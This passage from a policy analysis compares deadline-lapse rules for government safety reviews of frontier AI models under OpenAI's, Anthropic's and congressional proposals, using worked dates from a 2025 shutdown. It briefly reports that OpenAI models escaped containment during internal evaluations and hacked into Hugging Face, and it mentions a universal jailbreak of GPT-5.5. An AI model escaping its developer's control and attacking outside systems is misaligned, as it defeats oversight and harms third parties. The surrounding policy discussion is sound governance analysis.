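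OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress set a time limit for the review but doesn't say how long it should be. If CAISI misses the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer may deploy "without penalty", which is an express default-proceed rule. "Other constraints" is broad enough to include a government shutdown. On its face, it could also cover a delay that the developer caused, for example by giving CAISI access late, since the blueprint doesn't provide for pausing the clock.

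Under OpenAI's proposal, a missed deadline matters less than in the drug or merger systems, because the developer could release the model even if CAISI finished on time and advised against it. But the public loses the findings. The developer's main duty after an evaluation is to publish the results and respond to them, and without results it has nothing to publish or respond to. OpenAI doesn't explain whether CAISI would continue the evaluation after the release, or whether the developer would have to publish an unfinished one.

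Two other parts of the blueprint would still apply to a model released after its review lapsed. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a "recognized safety evaluation", so the developer could sell the model to the public but perhaps not to the government. That would give companies with federal customers a reason to help CAISI finish its review, although a private body's evaluation might also count as recognised. OpenAI also opposes blanket legal protection for companies that cause severe harm, so "without penalty" seems to mean that the release itself would break no rule, but a victim could still sue.

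The most detailed criticism of the clause comes from Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in her provision-by-provision review of the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). She objects that the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest", because CAISI is most likely to miss its deadline when it is busiest, and the developer is then free to release. She argues that this reverses the usual logic of precaution. For the worst risks, she doesn't think publicity or lawsuits are an adequate substitute, since paying damages after a catastrophe doesn't undo it.

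OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this, because the evaluations would become mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. The clause should therefore rarely take effect at first. But Congress would presumably judge CAISI's readiness only once, and CAISI could later lose staff or receive several models in the same month.

Khan also points out that there is no accepted way to measure two of the risks OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate, loss of control over a model and AI systems improving themselves. Even with enough staff, CAISI could be unsure whether it had finished an evaluation. A statute with a lapse clause would need to define a complete evaluation, perhaps as a fixed list of tests. Otherwise, CAISI and the developer could disagree about whether CAISI had missed the deadline.

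Khan suggests that Congress could either fund CAISI to match its workload or choose a different default, "such as a time-limited extension rather than an automatic green light". A time-limited extension suits a reviewer without a veto better than an ordinary default-block rule would. If developers had to wait until CAISI finished, it could stop a release by never finishing its review, even though it could not stop the same release by finding the model dangerous. A fixed extension gives CAISI more time to produce its findings without letting it block the release indefinitely.

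Khan doesn't propose a length for the extension or a rule for what follows if CAISI misses that date too. If the developer may release at that point, the extension is just a default-proceed rule with a longer deadline. It would help a reviewer who needs another two weeks but do little for one who hasn't started. Khan accepts that there is legitimate value in preventing any single government censor from blocking a company's release, but she considers the lack of a hard stop a real loss for safety.

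### When the court is the one that is late

Anthropic (2026) published its framework eight days after OpenAI's. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluation that runs out of time could put the developer in breach, whereas under OpenAI's plan it frees the developer to proceed. Independent evaluators, rather than the government, would regularly examine a developer's models and published risk reports, and the responsible government agency would then check whether the developer had met its obligations. The framework's list of violations includes cases where the evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access" to do the job properly.

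This gives the developer a reason to open its models to evaluators early, but it doesn't hold back the release. The evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which comes out every six months, so a new model can reach the public between reviews. The possible remedies are fines, a ban on releasing *further* covered models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The agency would also have to decide how much time was "sufficient", since the framework sets no number of days.

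The framework presents all of this as options. Anthropic is firm that developers should test their models and publish the results, but it leaves open how the government should block a dangerous model and suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. One option is to make the agency go to court for any remedy. For imminent catastrophic risks, the agency could act before going to court, using provisional remedies that would be "reversed after a set period if a court does not uphold them". Another option is to fast-track the lawsuit.

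The quoted phrase contains a lapse rule that a judge's delay would trigger. Suppose the set period were 30 days and the agency suspended a model on March 1. If the judge had not ruled by March 31, then on a literal reading the suspension would end because the court had not upheld it. A late ruling would have the same effect as a ruling against the agency. Drafters could avoid this by ending the suspension only when a judge refuses to uphold it, or by letting the judge extend it while the case is pending.

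In October Anthropic turned its framework into a draft bill and showed it privately to members of Congress. Politico reported on the draft on October 16. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The bill would bar every other agency from suspending the model.

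Published accounts of the draft mention no waiting period before release. If there is none, the developer may release its model whenever it likes, and the model stays available while Commerce prepares its case and the judge decides it, unless the judge orders otherwise. The merger rules also make the government persuade a judge, but they impose a waiting period first.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's proposed AI safety bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a Bloomberg report republished by The Business Times. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, its main rival in the House of Representatives.

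### Orders that expire after 45 or 90 days

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model without asking a judge. Under Section 8 of the July 22 text, the model must present an "imminent catastrophic risk", with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the act "a visibility bill at heart" with a strong enforcement power attached, because most of its other provisions concern disclosure and audits.

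The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. A final order needs a full written finding. Both kinds of order expire, and the dates are closely timed. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1 and everyone takes as long as the bill allows.

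| Step | Last date |
|---|---|
| Developer asks for an expedited hearing (10 days) | March 11 |
| Secretary holds the hearing and rules on it (30 days) | April 10 |
| Provisional order ends (45 days from service) | April 15 |
| Final order issued on April 15 ends (90 days) | July 14 |

If the Secretary rules on April 10, that leaves five days to issue a final order. If the ruling has not come by April 15, the provisional order ends. The Secretary then can't issue a final order, because the bill allows one only while a provisional order is in effect. A second provisional order against the same activity must rest on materially different facts. A missed deadline in the hearing could therefore permanently end the hold on the model, unless new facts emerged. Section 8 has no provision for pausing the 45 days, so they would keep running during a government shutdown in March.

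The Secretary can extend a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but they must make a new finding based on current facts before each period expires. Missing the July 14 renewal date would probably have the same drastic effect, because a new final order would have to begin with a provisional one. This is a strong default-proceed rule on the government's power to stop a model. It guards against a suspension that continues only because nobody ends it, as can happen with a chemical under review at EPA. But a busy department could miss the date and lose its hold on a model that was still just as dangerous.

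The default is reversed when the developer asks the Secretary to lift an order. The Secretary must grant or deny the request within 14 days, but the bill sets no consequence for missing that deadline. The order stays in force until it expires or the Secretary or a court ends it, so a missed deadline leaves it in place. This resembles the FDA's treatment of a sponsor's response to a clinical hold, except that the developer's wait ends, at the latest, when the order expires.

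A developer that sues would also have to keep its model off the market while the judge considers the case. Courts generally could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, and suing over a final order would not automatically suspend it. The judge would have to set a timetable within 10 days but would have no deadline for ruling. Under Anthropic's provisional remedies, by contrast, the model would return to the market if the judge took too long.

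None of these dates applies to a reviewer who hasn't finished examining a model. To issue even a provisional order, the Secretary must conclude that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Too little information to judge the risk is not sufficient grounds, though it is for the FDA and EPA. Licensed private assessors would examine the largest developers, and an assessor that found an imminent risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Section 8 sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond to a referral, and if the Secretary does nothing, the developer can carry on.

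Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a developer's work with a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any action that bypassed it. This looks like a response to the events of June, but an official might still avoid section 8 by claiming to act against a lesser danger, such as a security flaw in one model. A repeat of June under section 8 would at least come with written reasons and a hearing, though it could last longer, since Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days, well short of 45.

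The sponsors revised the bill in November, so the day counts in the July text may not survive into a final version.

### The time limits compared

The table covers the order, the proposals whose terms are known in some detail, and the June export controls.

| Instrument | Time limit | Who can stop a release | If the time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' access before release to trusted partners | Nobody, under this order | Silent; the developer may go ahead |
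| Export controls, June 2026 | None | Commerce Department | There was no deadline; the stop lasted until the government lifted it |
| OpenAI blueprint | Congress would set one | Nobody; CAISI only recommends | The developer may release "without penalty" |
| Anthropic framework (options) | A "set period" for provisional remedies | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | The remedy ends if no court has upheld it |
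| Anthropic draft bill, as reported | No waiting period mentioned | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The model stays available until the judge acts |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | 45 days at most | Secretary of Commerce | The stop ends |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | 90 days, renewable | Secretary of Commerce | The stop ends unless renewed in time |
| FRONTIER Act, request to lift an order | 14 days | Secretary of Commerce | Silent; the order stays until it expires |

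In most of the rows, the outcome favours the developer when an official or a judge is late. The exceptions are the June export controls and a late answer to a request to lift an order. In both cases, the government had already stopped the model. The proposals differ more in what they let officials do before the deadline. Officials could only recommend changes under OpenAI's plan, but could stop the release under the FRONTIER Act if they had already found a catastrophic danger.

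### Bills still being drafted

The Senate's main effort comes from Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. In September, Semafor described it as the only option with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said the legislation would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", but the senators had not released the text.

Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that the three were close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The dispute was reportedly over whether Commerce should have continuing powers to seek or impose a halt, beyond making developers disclose their risks. A lapse clause would mean little until that is settled. If the bill only required disclosure, a late review would not hold up a release. If Commerce had a standing power to intervene, the drafters would need to decide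 whether that power weakened after a review deadline passed.

In the House, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a limited emergency power to halt models that threaten immediate serious harm. Maloy said companies should be able to show they had done their homework before their systems are widely used. The announcement doesn't give a review period or a time limit for an emergency stop. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the legislative text, so they could still settle both points.

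Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework would go further than any of these by requiring approval before a developer releases a model. This would make the lapse rule far more important, because the developer couldn't release the model without an answer. *Brock* and *Barnhart* suggest that if Congress set a deadline without specifying a consequence for missing it, the developer would have to keep waiting.

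## Which default suits a frontier AI hold

By December 2026, there were proposals for both defaults. OpenAI wants developers to be allowed to release a model once its review has run late. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval before release. A developer whose review ran late would then have to wait, unless the bill made an exception. No US law imposes a frontier AI hold yet, but the events of 2026 and the long shutdown of 2025 allow a fairly concrete test of both rules.

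### The case for letting the release go ahead

Supporters of a default-proceed rule worry most about officials who block a model by never answering. The policy writer Dean Ball liked OpenAI's blueprint because CAISI, a civilian agency, would do most of its testing outside the classified system. He fears classified testing could become a licensing system in practice. The blogger thezvi quotes Ball in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* and thinks mandatory evaluation is hard to oppose as long as it has a time limit and doesn't block a release on its own.

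Two decisions in 2026 support the worry. The Trump administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the export controls as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, in which CAISI's test results seem to have counted for little. Under a default-block rule, such officials could hold up a disfavoured company's release by not responding, and the company would have no refusal to challenge.

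A lapse clause protects developers less than this suggests. thezvi expects that if an evaluation found something alarming enough, the security agencies would act with or without specific authority, and the major labs would cooperate. A developer could be free to release its model under the statute and still hold it back because an agency informally asked it to. Under a default-proceed rule, an administration could also favor a company by letting its reviews lapse.

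Waiting also has drawbacks. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, has warned that overzealous testing by any office could slow deployment and hinder innovation, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, blames Silicon Valley's objections for the collapse of the executive order's May draft, even though developers could have declined to take part.

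A hold can also reduce safety by delaying security fixes. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Software maintainers can fix such flaws sooner if they have the model. A hold that lets them use it during the review avoids much of this delay, and the June executive order already has a stage for trusted partners.

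How much a delay helps rivals depends on who they are. American competitors would face the same hold, and Chinese ones may be some way behind. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, trailed the leading American models by about eight months, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. A month's delay would probably use up less than an eighth of that lead, because the developer can keep building its next model while it waits. But by July, some in Washington had come to believe the gap was closing because of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. A shorter lead would strengthen the argument that delay helps rivals.

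### The case for making the developer wait

Khan's objection to OpenAI's plan applies to any default-proceed rule. An overloaded reviewer could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model be released, and later lawsuits can't undo a catastrophe.

OpenAI proposes making evaluations mandatory only once CAISI is ready for them. Supporters could add that there are only about five frontier developers, so CAISI's director would know every model in the queue and could tell staff to evaluate the most worrying one first. This would help when CAISI is busy but not when it is closed.

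Schiff gives a different reason. He said in October 2026 that companies can't police themselves because there is "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that voluntarily waits for a late reviewer loses customers to one that doesn't, and a default-block rule removes that disadvantage by making everyone wait. In a shutdown, though, a company that had released its model in September would have the market to itself while a rival that filed in October waited.

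The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 illustrates this side's argument. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI, needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final version before OpenAI released it. The newsletter's editor, Shakeel Hashim, objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model wasn't dangerous, though he did not claim that it was.

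A default-block rule would have made OpenAI wait for a second test. If six hours were enough to break the first version, that test might have taken days, an acceptable delay for a model with strong cyber capabilities. But drafters would have to decide how a fix affects the deadline. If every change to the safeguards restarted the 30 days, as an amendment restarts the 20 days for a securities filing, developers would have a reason to put off fixing problems until after the release.

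Waiting is also worth less if the tests are poor. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world, even for a task such as booking a flight. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the* (2026) quotes him explaining that checking the final answer can miss a serious mistake along the way. Under a default-block rule, a developer could wait months and then be cleared by tests that missed the danger.

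### Hosted models and published weights

A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A developer can instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copies back. Khan adds that a developer can't see what people do with published weights, so it would often not learn of an incident it was supposed to report.

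The share of harm that a recall can't undo is therefore close to 1 for published weights and lower, but still above zero, for a hosted model. Switching off a hosted model doesn't reverse a cyberattack that someone has already carried out with its help. Rivals can also train their own systems on its answers, a technique called distillation. Senior US officials accuse Chinese companies of copying some of the abilities of Claude and ChatGPT this way, and a copy would still work after the original was withdrawn.

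This difference favours default-proceed for hosted models and default-block for published weights, though a very dangerous hosted model might cause its worst damage before anyone noticed.

### What CAISI can handle

A default-proceed rule can keep reviewers prompt only if they have the capacity to finish their reviews. CAISI's budget for the task is small. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer counts about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year government loan, and reports that AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

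Recruiting experts may be harder than finding money. Khan expects the tests to use relatively little computing power and thinks the scarce resource is experts, whom AI companies pay far more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte much the same about recruitment.

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments since its founding in 2023, or about 15 a year, including some of unreleased models. If each of the five developers submitted six models a year, CAISI would receive 30 and, at its past pace, finish half of them. Each year, the other 15 would be released without a finished review under default-proceed, or added to the queue under default-block. If each developer submitted only its two most important models, CAISI would receive ten and could keep up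 under either rule.

How a statute defines a new model may therefore matter as much as its default. OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds to determine when a later version needs another evaluation. But the comparison is rough, because the past assessments were voluntary and a mandatory review might need to be much more thorough.

CAISI has also had an unsettled year. In April the White House forced out its new director within days, and his successor resigned in July. In June it stopped publishing its assessments, on instructions from administration officials. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent head, that the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

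A default-proceed rule is dangerous when an office has few staff, because it is likely to miss deadlines by accident, and so is a default-block rule when an office is under political pressure, because it might miss them on purpose. Without published assessments, outsiders could not tell whether an office had missed a deadline by accident or on purpose.

### Risks before the release

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models. OpenAI had not released the escaped models to the public, so neither default would have prevented the attack.

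A default-block rule keeps a model away from customers, but the developer can still run it, test it and use it to write code for the next model. The risks of that internal use continue however long the wait lasts. Developers also keep much of the model's benefit, so a hold may hurt them less than it hurts their customers.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act addresses this by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public use. Evaluators who already know a model when the developer files it for release should need less time, so fewer reviews would lapse. But most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, and the same question arises if a review lapses before internal use. Making the developer wait would then stop its research as well as its sales, while letting it proceed could lead to another escape.

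### A model submitted on October 1, 2025

Suppose a 30-day hold had been in force in 2025 and a developer submitted a model to CAISI on October 1, the first day of the shutdown. The 30 days would have ended on October 31. The shutdown lasted 43 days, as Eos' *Partial Shutdown Over DHS Funding Ensnares Education, Health* notes, so the reviewers would have returned on November 13. Assume they did no work on the submission before then and needed the full 30 days once they started.

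Under a default-proceed rule, the developer could have released the model on November 1 without CAISI having examined it, and nobody would have been at work to order a stop for the next 12 days. If the reviewers had continued after the release, they would have finished on December 13, when the public had been using the model for six weeks. If the developer had learned of a severe defect that day, it could have switched off a hosted model but could not have recalled published weights.

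Under a default-block rule, the developer would have waited until December 13, which is 73 days instead of 30. At the invented cost of $5 million a day used earlier, the extra 43 days would cost $215 million. With the same invented figure of $25 billion for irreparable harm, the longer wait is worthwhile if the chance of a severe defect is above about 0.9%. But nobody could have calculated this on October 31, because nobody knew how long the shutdown would last.

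Other developers would have been waiting too. If four models had arrived during the shutdown and CAISI could review only two at a time, the last two reviews would have started on December 13 and finished on January 12.

The assumption that every reviewer stayed at home may be too strict. US law lets agencies keep staff at work in emergencies that threaten human life or property. Under a default-block rule, CAISI would struggle to argue that an unreleased model is an emergency, since the model couldn't reach the public without approval. Under a default-proceed rule, the approaching release would give the agency a better argument for calling reviewers in.

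A similar lapse could happen again soon. Federal funding was due to expire on December 11, 2026, and Trapnell (2026) wrote in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that this would cause the year's third funding lapse unless Congress acted.

### Rules between the two defaults

Drafters can also choose an intermediate rule, between default-proceed and default-block. The table shows how six such rules would apply to the October model, under the same assumptions about the reviewers.

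| Rule | Earliest public release | Review completed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Default-proceed | November 1 | None |
| One automatic 30-day extension, then default-proceed | December 1 | 17 days |
| Default-proceed if hosted, default-block if weights are published | November 1 or December 13 | None, or full |
| Default-block only above a capability threshold | November 1 or December 13 | None, or full |
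| Clock stops during a shutdown | December 13 | Full |
| Substitute reviewer takes over on October 31 | December 1, if it also needs 30 days | Full |
| Deemed approval with conditions and a stop power | November 1 | None, but the review continues |
| Default-block | December 13 | Full |

**A single extension.** The single extension Khan suggests for CAISI would help a reviewer who needs another week to retest a corrected safeguard, as AISI did with GPT-5.5. But if the extension is automatic, reviewers and developers will soon plan for 60 days instead of 30. Its length also matters a great deal, since a 14-day extension would have given the reviewers of the October model one day at work. Drafters could require the reviewer to list the outstanding tests, which would make the extension harder to waste.

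An extension would suit CAISI if its late reviews usually finished within a few weeks. Nobody outside the government can check this, because CAISI doesn't publish how long its assessments take.

The default could depend on the form of release, with one rule for hosted models and another for published weights. A reviewer can apply this distinction on the day of filing without running any tests. The default could also work in steps, so that a missed deadline would let the developer move from internal use to trusted partners but not straight to the public. Those partners would be roughly like the first volunteers in a drug trial, a small group that the developer can watch.

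The rule would fall hardest on companies that publish weights, and only on those that US law can reach. It could not stop a Chinese company from publishing a similar model. If people could already download weights with the same abilities, a long wait for an American developer would prevent little harm. The rule would also need to require a separate filing for weights. Otherwise, a developer could let the review of its hosted model lapse and publish the weights a month later. Some hosted models may also be too dangerous to release just because a regulator missed its deadline. The case for the rule would be stronger if evidence showed that developers detect serious misuse within hours rather than weeks, because after weeks a stop would usually come too late.

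**Default-block above a threshold.** If the regulator missed its deadline, most models would go ahead and only the most dangerous would wait, but it is difficult to decide which those are. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Reviewers can check those figures on the day of filing, but the figures measure size rather than danger. Nearly every flagship model from the five developers would probably qualify, so a lapse rule using this threshold would be close to default-block for everyone.

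Testing what a model can do would sort models better, but the June executive order gives that job to the NSA with no deadline, so the sorting could itself run late. A model that nobody had classified in October 2025 would have needed its own default. Drafters could instead use the developer's test results and punish false reports, but developers would then have a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities. Sorting models by ability becomes attractive if researchers agree on a quick test with a threshold that few models exceed. That seems more likely for biology and hacking than for loss of control, which has no accepted measure yet.

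With **a clock that stops in a shutdown**, the October model could not have been released merely because the government had closed. Once the government reopened, the developer would have known the new date. Stopping the clock does not help with an overloaded reviewer, though. It also delays developers over a dispute in Congress that they can't influence, and three closures in a year would interrupt the clock three times.

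The rule also needs to define a shutdown precisely, including whose closure stops the clock. Parts of the government closed for a few days starting January 31, 2026. Eos lists Defense, Treasury and Homeland Security among the closed departments, but not Commerce, which houses CAISI. According to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), the agencies that the June order told to write the criteria for covered models are in those three departments. CAISI could presumably have kept testing while some of the people it relied on were at home, although intelligence work usually continues through a closure. The rule makes most sense if shutdowns cause most lapses and one office does the whole review.

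**A substitute reviewer or judge.** If CAISI hasn't decided by the deadline, another body could take over the review. AISI has more money and staff, already tests American models and stays open during US government shutdowns. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, an article on the government's unpublished review framework, Conner (2026) asks whether developers may share their models with other governments at all. Congress might also refuse to let a foreign agency decide what an American company can sell. Even a well-funded evaluator can run out of time, as AISI did with GPT-5.5.

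Private evaluators avoid the diplomatic problem. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills both rely on independent organisations, and Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But developers pay these firms, can limit what they see and can stop using them. A judge is independent of both sides, but would have no findings to review if CAISI had never begun its evaluation. A substitute works only if it has had access to the model since the day of filing, so this rule would suit a system in which outside evaluators already work inside the companies.

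Under **deemed approval with conditions and a stop power**, the developer may release on November 1, but it must keep the model hosted, leave its declared safeguards in place, record misuse and give the reviewers access until they finish. This keeps the delay short and lets the review continue after the missed deadline. The June export controls showed that the government can get a hosted model taken offline very quickly, but also why a stop order would need written reasons and an expiry date. A drafter might prefer to treat the missed deadline as the end of a waiting period rather than as an approval, because that is easier to reverse.

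A government shutdown would weaken the regulator's stop power, as it does the SEC's. The conditions would still bind the developer, and a duty to switch off the model after certain incidents would apply without an official's order. This rule is the best of the six for models whose harm builds up gradually, but the worst for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single user could do irreparable harm before anyone ordered a stop.

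CAISI's present condition is a good reason for drafters to combine these rules. If the regulator missed its deadline, a developer could release a hosted model, subject to conditions and a power to stop the release. The developer would have to wait if it planned to publish the weights, or if its own tests showed dangerous biological or cyber abilities. To keep that wait from becoming an indefinite veto, the statute could pause the deadline during a government shutdown, allow one 30-day extension, and then refer the case to a substitute who must decide.

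If a developer had submitted a dangerous model on October 1, 2025, the clock would have started on November 13 and run out on December 13. The extension would have ended on January 12, and the substitute would have taken over only then, 103 days after the filing. Few developers would accept that delay unless their trusted partners could use the model in the meantime.
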